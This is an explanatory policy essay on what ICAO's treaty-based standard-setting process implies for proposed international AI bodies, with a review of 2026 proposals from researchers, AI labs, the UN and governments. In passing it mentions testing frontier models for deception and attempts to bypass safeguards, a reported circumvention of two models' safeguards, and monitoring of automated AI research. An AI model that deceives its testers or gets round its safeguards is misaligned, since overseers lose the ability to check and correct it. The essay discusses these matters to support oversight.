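# What ICAO's record on new technology implies for international AI standard-setting

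## How ICAO makes a standard

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which 193 states agree on common rules for civil flight. Its formal process for writing or changing a rule takes about two years, while the capabilities of AI models change every year. People who want a similar body for AI and people who think one would fail both cite ICAO's record.

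ICAO often comes up in the AI debate alongside other international institutions. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies, grouped it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the physics laboratory CERN and several bodies for climate science and finance. In the foreword, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, concluded that choosing the best analogy matters less than the functions AI governance needs. They credited ICAO with the function of defining global standards.

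### The Chicago Convention and the bodies under it

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention) on 7 December 1944. By ICAO's account, the organisation was established on 4 April 1947, after 26 states ratified the treaty. The treaty sets out the duties of states and the powers of ICAO's bodies. The technical rules are in 19 annexes, which ICAO can amend without renegotiating the treaty.

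This arrangement avoids amending the treaty, which can take years. Under Article 94 of the Convention (text published by the legal database PacLII), an amendment needs two thirds of the Assembly's votes and then ratification by at least two thirds of the member states. In October 2016, states signed two protocols that only added seats to two ICAO bodies. Each needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO announced that the 128th had arrived on 12 June 2026, nine years and eight months later.

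All 193 member states belong to the Assembly, which ICAO describes as its sovereign body. Each state has one vote, and the Assembly meets at least once every three years. It approves the budget, sets general policy and elects the Council, but the Council adopts the standards.

The Council is a permanent body in Montréal. It grew from 36 members to 40 when the protocols took effect, so most descriptions of ICAO, including some of its own web pages, are out of date. The Assembly filled the four new seats on 20 November 2026, with 133 votes each for Ethiopia and Türkiye, 125 for Oman and 110 for Indonesia, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). Article 50 requires the Assembly to give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, then to the states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, then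 to regions that would otherwise have no seat. The full membership list after the vote, in Thome's *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026), includes the United States, China, India and the larger European states, but not Russia.

The Air Navigation Commission is responsible for technical work. The protocols raised its size from 19 to 21, although ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* still listed 19 commissioners on 1 October 2026, one of them a Russian nominee. States nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them for three years, but they serve as independent experts, not as government representatives. The Commission usually holds three sessions a year, each of about nine weeks with a three-week recess in the middle. Under it, panels of specialists from states and industry draft the rules. The Secretariat, ICAO's permanent staff, handles the paperwork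 between these bodies and does some of the simpler drafting.

### Standards and Recommended Practices

The annexes contain two grades of rule, Standards and Recommended Practices, together called SARPs. ICAO adopts a rule as a Standard when it considers uniform application necessary, and as a Recommended Practice when it considers it desirable. According to *Making SARPs*, a guide from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), ICAO expects states to conform to Standards and to notify it if they cannot. States should also do their best to comply with Recommended Practices, but ICAO only invites them to report when they do not.

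There are more than 12,000 SARPs, and an Assembly resolution sets out what form they should take. In 2022 the United States presented a working paper to ICAO's Assembly that proposed changes to this resolution and reproduced its text. Under that text, SARPs are to be "broad, mature and stable provisions" that specify functional and performance requirements, with the detailed technical specifications in separate documents as far as possible. A performance requirement sets the result and leaves the engineering open, which helps a rule stay useful as equipment changes. The condition that provisions be "mature" is harder to apply to AI, because the technology must be settled enough for experts to know which requirements will still make sense in ten years.

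### From proposal to applicability date

Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, an article from ICAO's magazine, lists accident reports as a common source of new work, along with the Assembly, regional bodies, individual states and industry. For example, accident investigators who keep finding that cockpit voice recorders have recorded over the part of the flight they need might recommend recorders that hold 25 hours of sound. Before anyone drafts a rule, the Commission has to approve a job card, a form that describes the problem, the steps towards solving it and a timeline. The Secretariat can handle a simple item and may set up a small study group to help. A complex item goes to a panel, whose members work in meetings and by correspondence until they agree on a text. The length of this stage varies because each job card has its own timeline.

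The panel's draft then goes to the Commission for a preliminary review, which normally deals only with the controversial points. After that, the Secretariat sends the draft in a State Letter to every member state and the relevant international organisations, which normally have three months to reply. The Secretariat analyses the comments, and the Commission holds a final review, settles the wording and passes the proposal to the Council.

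Under Article 90 of the Convention, two thirds of the Council (27 of 40 members) must vote for an annex or an amendment to one, at a meeting called for that purpose. Within two weeks of the vote, which counts as the date of adoption, ICAO circulates an interim text called the "Green Edition". States then have three months to register disapproval. If a majority of all member states (97 of 193) does so, the amendment does not take effect. Otherwise it becomes effective four months after adoption, with the extra month allowed for preparation. A state that does nothing therefore helps the amendment take effect, whereas under Article 94 it holds the amendment back.

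The applicability date, when states should be applying the rule, normally comes another four months after the effective date. ICAO has set one common applicability date a year, in November. Bolt Flight's *Icao Amendment Process*, an explainer on an aviation website, gives March as the usual month of adoption, which is consistent with a rule taking effect in July and applying in November. A proposal that just misses one year's cycle may have to wait for the next.

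An ICAO standard is usually said to take two years, but sources measure that period between different events. ICAO estimates about two years from the initial proposal to formal adoption, though the time varies with the nature and priority of the subject. IFATCA gives the same estimate, but later in the same guide it counts roughly two years from the Commission's preliminary review to the applicability date. By ICAO's estimate, the voice recorder rule would apply about two years and eight months after the initial proposal. By IFATCA's second estimate, it would apply about two years after the preliminary review, and the panel's work before that review would take additional time. Comparisons between ICAO's pace and that of AI should therefore state which events mark the start and end of the two years.

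The fixed periods, three months for consultation and eight between adoption and application, account for less than half of IFATCA's two years. The rest goes on reviews, redrafting and waiting for the next meeting. The Convention requires very little of this time, so ICAO's normal pace is largely a choice. Article 90 requires a Council vote and lets an amendment take effect within three months of its submission to states, unless the Council prescribes a longer period. It does not mention prior consultation, which rests on the Assembly's resolution. The resolution's text in the American paper allows the Council to skip consultation when it considers urgent action necessary, and limits each annex to one amendment per calendar year so that national regulations can stay stable. IFATCA accepts that the process may seem very long, but defends it as giving states and organisations as many chances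 as possible to take part.

An applicability date does not guarantee that manufacturers and regulators will be ready. The United States told the Assembly in 2022 that some recent dates were "not achievable from the outset" worldwide, and its examples included the provisions on 25-hour voice recorders. Manufacturers have to design and build equipment, regulators have to write national rules, and correcting an unrealistic date takes another amendment. Article 41 of the Convention adds a further delay for airworthiness standards by exempting any type of aircraft or equipment whose prototype goes to the national authorities for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. These official timings do not show how far ICAO has lagged behind new technology in practice.

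### What states must do, and how they opt out

Article 37 gives each state a general duty to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules wherever uniformity will help air navigation. To that end, ICAO must adopt and amend SARPs on eleven listed subjects, from communications systems and airworthiness to accident investigation, and on other matters of safety, regularity and efficiency "as may from time to time appear appropriate". That last phrase allows ICAO to take up a technology nobody had imagined in 1944 without seeking permission from 128 parliaments or governments.

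Article 90 requires the Council to submit each adopted annex to every state and to notify all states when the annex comes into force. It gives states the right to disapprove an annex and imposes no new obligation on them.

Article 38 lets a state depart from a Standard if it finds compliance impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule. The state must notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the Standard, and the Council must immediately inform all other states. For an amendment, Article 38 gives the state sixty days from adoption to notify ICAO, and within that time the state can also say what action it proposes to take. ICAO's working calendar allows more time. IFATCA puts the notification date one month before the applicability date, or roughly seven months after adoption.

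If a country's airlines cannot obtain the new voice recorders by November, its aviation authority files a difference in October at the latest, normally through ICAO's online system. The authority identifies the Standard and describes the national rule that departs from it. Under the Assembly's text, it should also give the reason and the date by which the state expects to comply. If the difference is significant, the authority publishes it in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official manual for anyone flying in that country. The airlines then keep using the old recorders. ICAO does not rule on whether compliance was impracticable, and it does not need to, because the state's own judgement that a difference is necessary is sufficient under Article 38.

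A state that opts out of a standard can still face restrictions abroad. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness and crew licences only if the requirements behind them at least meet ICAO's minimum standards. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft fails to satisfy an international airworthiness standard when it is certified, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and it may then fly internationally only with the permission of each state it enters. ICAO's audits and the loss of access to large markets put stronger pressure on states, but these lie mostly outside these articles.

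### Votes on paper, consensus in practice

Under ICAO's rules, the Assembly decides by a majority of votes cast and the Council by a majority of its members, except that adopting an annex requires a two-thirds vote of the Council. Most of the agreement has to be reached before any of these votes. According to IFATCA, a panel's draft is ready for the Commission once the panel has reached consensus, and the Commission adjusts the wording again after states have commented. CANSO (2020), the trade body for air navigation service providers and an official observer at ICAO, also describes ICAO as working with states and industry "to reach consensus" on SARPs.

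The right to file a difference largely explains why. Twenty-seven Council members could outvote the other thirteen on a Standard, but each of the thirteen could then file a difference and leave its own rules unchanged. If the United States or China were among them, the Standard would lose much of its point. Uniform practice depends on governments being willing to apply the Standard, so it makes sense to take the time to persuade them first.

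According to Bolt Flight's explainer, a majority of states has never disapproved an amendment. This is plausible, but the explainer is a weak source for a claim about almost eighty years of practice. The record is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because blocking an amendment would take 97 governments, all writing in within three months, and a government that dislikes a Standard can much more easily file a difference. According to the Assembly text in the American paper, the number of these filings has increased and many states struggle to keep up with frequent amendments, even though ICAO changes each annex no more than once a year.

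If ICAO's official two years are counted from the preliminary review, they leave out the panel stage, when experts are still working toward agreement. Experts do not yet agree on many questions about advanced AI, so for standards on those questions, most of the waiting could come before the two years begin.

### What an AI standard could specify

An international AI standard would need to be about as specific as the requirement for 25 hours of sound. It could prescribe capability tests for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. It would state which dangerous abilities a developer must test for before release, by what method, and what result triggers further duties. Help with chemical or biological weapons is an obvious ability to test for, since Microsoft's report lists it among the risks on which there is already broad agreement that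 countries should act together. For a model that crosses the threshold, the standard could require safeguards, perhaps as ICAO does, by setting the result (outsiders cannot steal the model or get that help from it) and letting the developer choose the means. The standard could also define incidents and require reports of them. Article 26 of the Convention is close to a template for this. When an aircraft from one member state has an accident in another, the state where it happened must open an inquiry if the accident involved death or serious injury or pointed to a serious technical defect, and must send its findings to the state of registration. An AI version would have to settle which failures count, who reports them to whom and how soon, and whether a dangerous act that a developer caught during its own testing counts as an incident.

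## The case for a global AI body modelled on ICAO

A government can regulate its own AI developers strictly and still have little protection against a model from abroad. Many models can be used over the internet from anywhere, a thief can make an exact copy of a model's digital files, and someone who designs a pathogen with a model's help in one country can release it in another. Strict rules also put a country's firms at a disadvantage if its neighbours have none. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warned that governments might loosen their rules to give their own firms an edge, in a "race to the bottom". They proposed an international body, modelled partly on ICAO, that would set a common minimum and leave each state to enforce it.

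*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had set out a looser version earlier that summer. The detailed form of the idea comes from these two papers. They share three authors (Robert Trager, Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie), and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft worked on one or the other, so they are better read as one school of thought than as two independent endorsements.

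### Certifying states, not firms

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards for civilian AI, which they define as all AI except what a state builds under its own authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They exclude military AI because arms control is slow and often fails, and because private firms were building most of the leading models. Within civilian AI, they focus on frontier models.

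Under jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would assess the states where developers work, checking whether each state has written the international standards into its own law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. The IAIO would leave licensing to national regulators, and Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence. One covers models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, another covers the firms that train such models, and the third covers data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A developer would tell the regulator in advance what it planned to train, and on which data and hardware. The developer or an outside party would then test the system for dangers. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed projects.

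These thresholds were only examples, but they show how quickly such a standard can become outdated. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would fall about fiftyfold between mid-2023 and the end of 2026. Part of the saving comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations, so a developer could now match the ability of a model at the 2023 threshold while staying well below that threshold. Trager and colleagues accept that someone would have to keep adjusting the thresholds.

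Trade rules would give the certificates their force. Certified states would refuse imports of any product whose supply chain contains AI from an uncertified state, and could stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to that state. According to the paper's appendix, such bans appear compatible with world trade law on a first reading, since the treaties let states restrict trade for safety or essential security if the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily.

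In the stronger version of the scheme, a state must put these trade rules into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave the trouble and expense to the others. Under this version the punishment happens by default, and a government that wanted to spare the offender would have to change its own law and risk its own certificate.

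Trager and colleagues would have national regulators, rather than international inspectors, monitor AI developers. OpenAI's leaders had suggested something like international inspections in May 2023, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model. Trager and colleagues object that inspectors would need deep access to the most advanced systems and could carry their secrets abroad. They also object that the IAEA's last resort, a referral to the UN Security Council, is slow and highly political. National regulators would act as a "firewall" between the developers and the international body. A state too small or poor to build its own technical agency could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but would keep the power to punish them.

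The scheme does not strictly need a treaty, because states could adopt the trade rules one by one. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership with industry. They suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. If a broad group of states could not agree, they would start with a small one. They want states to settle the structure within six months of a summit, and cite the Chicago Convention, which governments negotiated in about a month. Ratification, however, delayed ICAO's start until 1947.

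### What comes from aviation, shipping and finance

The division of labour comes from ICAO, which audits how well each state oversees its aviation and publishes the results, but cannot ground airlines. National authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration decide whether to admit a country's airlines. ICAO's technical panels are also a precedent for drawing on industry's knowledge, which matters for AI because most of the people who can write the standards work for a few private organisations.

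The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits states in a similar way, and other states can detain a non-compliant state's ships or turn them away from port. Ships from compliant states also face costly inspections and delays if they deal with the ports of non-compliant states. This pressure on third parties is the nearest precedent for a rule about supply chains. Some IMO rules also require states to write enforcement into domestic law, and Trager and colleagues report that this has worked well.

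The proposal follows the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, in checking results as well as laws. The FATF assesses a country against eleven outcomes and puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list.

The IAIO's design is therefore based less on ICAO than the argument for it suggests. Its import ban goes further than anything in aviation. A government that bars a country's airlines still lets in that country's goods and passengers on other carriers, but to enforce the IAIO's ban, members would have to trace a model through every product built with it.

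### A state that fails certification

Suppose a developer in a mid-sized country trains a frontier model and sells access to it abroad. A software company in a second country builds a medical-records product on the model and sells the product to hospitals in a third. The second and third countries are certified. The developer's home country has copied the IAIO's standards into its law, but its regulator has four engineers and has approved every application without running a test.

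The IAIO's assessors read the law, question the regulator and conclude that it cannot enforce the rules, so the IAIO withholds the certificate. It has no power to fine the developer or order the model offline. Even this first step could go wrong. The assessors need to know what good testing of a frontier model looks like, and Trager and colleagues expect leading states to keep some of that knowledge to themselves. The home government may also suspect that rivals are using the assessment to learn about its firms, or that rivals' votes on the board decided the result.

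The other governments act next. Customs officers in the third country can do little, because the product arrives over the internet. A market regulator would have to make sellers declare which models their products contain, and then stop sales of the medical-records software. The software company would switch to a model from a certified country, and the developer would lose a customer.

Evasion is easiest at this stage. The seller can hide which model it uses, buy access through a subsidiary in a certified country, or use the model only to write the product's code, which leaves nothing in the finished software for a regulator to find. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, buyers already hold copies and there is no sale to block. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods, but they expect export-control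 law to adapt and point to new techniques for recording where a digital file came from.

Countries that export chips could meanwhile refuse to supply the developer's data centres. This would work slowly, because the chips installed there would keep running.

If enough customers leave, the developer presses its own government to fix the problem. The government hires more engineers, or asks the IAIO to monitor the firm, and applies again for certification. Alternatively, the developer moves to a certified country. Its old home loses an industry, but the firm comes under a regulator that can oversee it properly.

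If the state that fails is the United States or China, other members would have to cut themselves off from models and chips that their own economies use, and many would probably decline. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow, and the strong version of the scheme could shrink to the weaker one or collapse. The threat of exclusion works best on countries that would lose more from it than the other members would, and the countries with the most advanced developers are the least likely to be in that position.

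### Standards, monitoring and the conditions attached

Ho and colleagues consider four possible institutions: a scientific panel, a partnership to widen access to advanced AI, a joint safety research project, and what they call an Advanced AI Governance Organization. The last is the one that resembles ICAO.

The body's first task would be to set standards and help states apply them. Shared standards would save each national regulator from working out safety rules alone, put some pressure on governments to adopt them, and make it easier for firms to operate across borders. Ho and colleagues name ICAO, the FATF and the International Telecommunication Union as bodies that already do this kind of work.

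Monitoring is a separate task, which they think may become necessary where states have an incentive to undercut one another. The least intrusive form is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO, the IMO and the FATF go further and check whether states have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Inspecting large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, would be more intrusive still. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

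They attach several conditions to the idea, and the one about speed is the most relevant to ICAO's record. International standard-setting "tends to be a slow process", they write, so the organisation may have to work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures. They would let a small group of leading or like-minded states deal with urgent risks first, and bring in a broad membership where lasting consensus matters more. The remaining states could be harder to enlist later because the rules would already be written.

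States also need a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest money and technical help, privileged access to AI or computing power, and import restrictions like those in the IAIO plan. The organisation's scope has to be narrow enough to manage, so it would concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. But the set of systems that count as advanced keeps changing, because models at the frontier one year are outdated and widely available the next. Ho and colleagues conclude that such an organisation may be valuable if the risks of misuse and accident are global and if countries cannot defend themselves with their own technical measures.

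### Who makes the case in 2026

By 2026 various people were calling for a global AI body, though few of them had the full IAIO plan in mind. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), an opinion article republished by the National University of Singapore's AI institute, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Chesterman and Hall had both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, and they were replying in part to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had just called for a forum led by the United States. Their proposed agency would support common standards for safety testing, model evaluation and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory capacity, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks.

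The proposed agency would not license every model, and it "need not begin as a universal treaty body". Committed states, scientists and companies could start it without waiting for the United States and China, whose participation Chesterman and Hall consider indispensable only in the long run. The article does not mention ICAO, but the agency shares the functions of an ICAO for AI. It lacks the trade sanctions that are meant to make states comply under the IAIO plan.

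*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025; preprint November 2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, powers to set standards and some authority to oversee their implementation. Conventions could gradually make the standards binding. The platform would draw on ICAO's "normative system", along with climate science assessments, peer review in nuclear safety and the international health regulations. The report adds that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", because the technology keeps changing and spans so many fields.

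The group of supporters is again fairly small. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-wrote the IAIO paper and co-led the World Internet Conference project with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wendy Hall contributed to that project. Yet the two plans conflict on enforcement. The IAIO's members could withhold chips from states that fail certification, while the World Internet Conference report condemns export controls and "technological blockades" as a cause of fragmentation.

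The most prominent recent call came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged states to develop a framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight, and wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), described a weaker request, that states "begin discussions". The difference matters because a year is enough time to open talks but very little time to finish them. Guterres leaves office at the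 end of December, so his successor will have to take up the deadline.

A day later Guterres used aviation as an example before the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him saying that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "earned that trust because we acted to hold their makers to account". In aviation, national regulators do most of that work, because ICAO addresses its standards to states. Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks. An ICAO-like body could provide these, but so could an agreement that created no new organisation.

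Britain's plan is also for an agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

### What ICAO's example is said to prove

Supporters cite ICAO first as evidence that rivals can share technical rules. China's aviation law recognises foreign crew licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, and Trager and colleagues note that the European Union has a similar regulation. But they concede that the great powers have compatible interests in aviation and partly divergent ones in AI. They expect the powers to share a narrower interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous models away from smaller groups that might threaten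 these powers. The precedent holds only if that interest is strong enough for a government to accept rules that slow its own leading firms.

ICAO's members also kept their own regulators and laws, which suggests that a state can join a global regime without giving up authority over its industry. The IAIO would be stricter than ICAO, however. Under Article 38 a state can declare a difference and remain a member, whereas a state that departed from the IAIO's minimum would risk losing its certificate and therefore its access to every certified market. And if ICAO mostly adopted what a few powerful regulators had already decided, other states still enforced the rules but had much less say in setting them.

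The evidence that poorer states gain capacity is more direct. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO's staff to train people on site, while France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. ICAO later reported that the country had resolved a significant safety concern. To do the same, an AI body would need to find experts to lend, and for now most of them work for the companies whose models it would help to regulate.

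The plan also depends on issuing standards before the models they describe fall out of use. Trager and colleagues believe that their regime can be "agile and iterative", perhaps particularly if a private body or a public-private partnership runs it, on the model of the International Organization for Standardization. To gain speed, they are willing to give up the intergovernmental form that makes ICAO a precedent for cooperation between states.

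Finally, the case for copying ICAO depends on ICAO having made flying safer. As evidence that it did, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold rise in passengers. The improvement is enormous, but aircraft, engines, navigation and training all changed over those 75 years, and comparing two dates cannot separate ICAO's contribution from the effects of those changes. The same paper, drawing on an interview with a senior British aviation safety official, attributes much of the direct effect on safety to a wider network of national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports. The case for copying ICAO holds only if that network would have improved safety less without common international standards.

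## The case for leading countries setting AI rules first

Trager and colleagues would start with a small group of states only if a broad group could not agree. In the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead proposed a small group from the start. The United States would lead on standards for frontier models, its allies would contribute or follow, and other countries could join later.

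### Why a few countries could act sooner

Very few countries can build frontier models. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

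The people who know how to test these models increasingly work for the companies that make them, and outsiders depend on those companies for access. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a company now admits outside testers at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, for one release at a time. A government with authority over the company could require access by law, but most of ICAO's 193 members have no frontier developer under their authority.

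The United States has also shown that it can enforce a decision quickly, while ICAO has no comparable power over airlines. On 12 June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide to comply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

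AI would keep advancing while leading countries waited for every state to agree on rules. According to the UN panel, AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. ICAO estimates that a standard takes two years to develop. At the panel's rate, that capacity would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in that time.

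The UN's own talks support the argument for leading countries starting first, because neither the Global Dialogue on AI Governance nor the UN's scientific panel is in a position to issue a testing standard soon. All 193 member states could attend the first Dialogue in Geneva in July, which followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. In those consultations, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The next session is in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate beyond it. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought that would politicise its evidence.

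These facts are a reason to start without most countries, but not without China, which has more of this computing power than all other countries outside the United States combined.

### From the G7 lunch to a standards body

G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives on the last day of their June 2026 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, with China excluded from that trade. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would analyse capabilities and risks and set accepted standards for testing. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. The lunch produced no binding commitments, and most public information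 about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC and from OpenAI's briefing.

Altman developed his idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he named global aviation safety rules as a model, along with international financial standards and the IAEA. His forum would include governments and independent experts, act as a check on the labs, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman offers access as a reward, but withdrawing it would work much like the IAIO's trade bans.

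Aviation is an awkward precedent for a forum with one country in charge, because no state can adopt an ICAO standard on its own. The precedent would fit better if most of ICAO's rules had started out as American or European ones. Altman also didn't specify how the rules would be enforced. SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft, whereas labs train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. Amodei preferred something closer to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates companies directly.

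The most detailed proposal is Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. It calls for an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

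The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the score on each that makes a model "Frontier-class". A developer whose model reached those scores would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. The developer would also work with the body on any critical weakness found after release. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

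To keep up with AI, the body Hassabis proposes would update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy, whereas ICAO amends each annex no more than once a year. Defining the frontier by what models can do would also hold up better than the IAIO's computing thresholds as algorithms improve. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

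However, frequent updates do not make a test valid. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the science of assessing frontier models is not settled, and that a certificate issued at one moment means little if the model keeps changing. They would instead certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and describe any early evaluation as provisional.

Restricting access to the American market also has limits. Suppose a Chinese company is about to publish an open-weight model that reaches the frontier thresholds. Hassabis's framework could apply, since it covers models from any country, open or closed. If the model failed the tests, American firms could not lawfully deploy it, and the developer would lose American customers. But the company could still publish the model, and people abroad could download it and use it to harm Americans.

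### The federal plan stalls and the companies go on

Demis Hassabis told Axios he hoped the U.S.-led global AI watchdog he had called for would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

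OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that nobody had specified its enforcement powers. Industry would fund it, as it does FINRA, but unlike FINRA it would have no federal supervision.

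Other companies objected. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but complained about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Hassabis's exemption for smaller models answers part of Gomez's complaint, but a company that catches up with the leaders would still have to pass tests that its competitors helped design.

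A US executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing and gives only a consultative role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency with the most relevant expertise. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has separate agreements to evaluate models from five companies.

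On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to check against.

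If the administration meets that second date, it will have gone from signature to minimum standards in about four months. That is much faster than ICAO, but it involves only one government and six willing companies. It also covers how companies control themselves, not which models are safe to release. The Accord could be a national foundation for international standards, but it does not yet give other countries a standard to adopt.

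### Standards that are not licences

On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asks the United States to lead other countries in developing standards for frontier models. They would do this through CAISI, national industry bodies and the AI safety institutes of ten countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. The list of countries in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) does not include China.

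A particular focus of the plan is recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems that do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. Standards could set out how to measure the amount of a company's research that is automated, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and common severity levels for incidents. OpenAI wants companies to report incidents that occur during testing as well as after release, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. An AI version of ICAO's accident rules would then cover dangerous acts that a developer catches in its own tests.

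OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" and that each government would decide whether and how to put them into its law. Hassabis, by contrast, wants a test that a model must eventually pass before it enters the American market. OpenAI does support some binding rules. Twelve days before it wrote this, Lehane (2026) had called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Taken together, the two OpenAI texts propose that countries agree on how to measure risk and that each legislature decide what to require.

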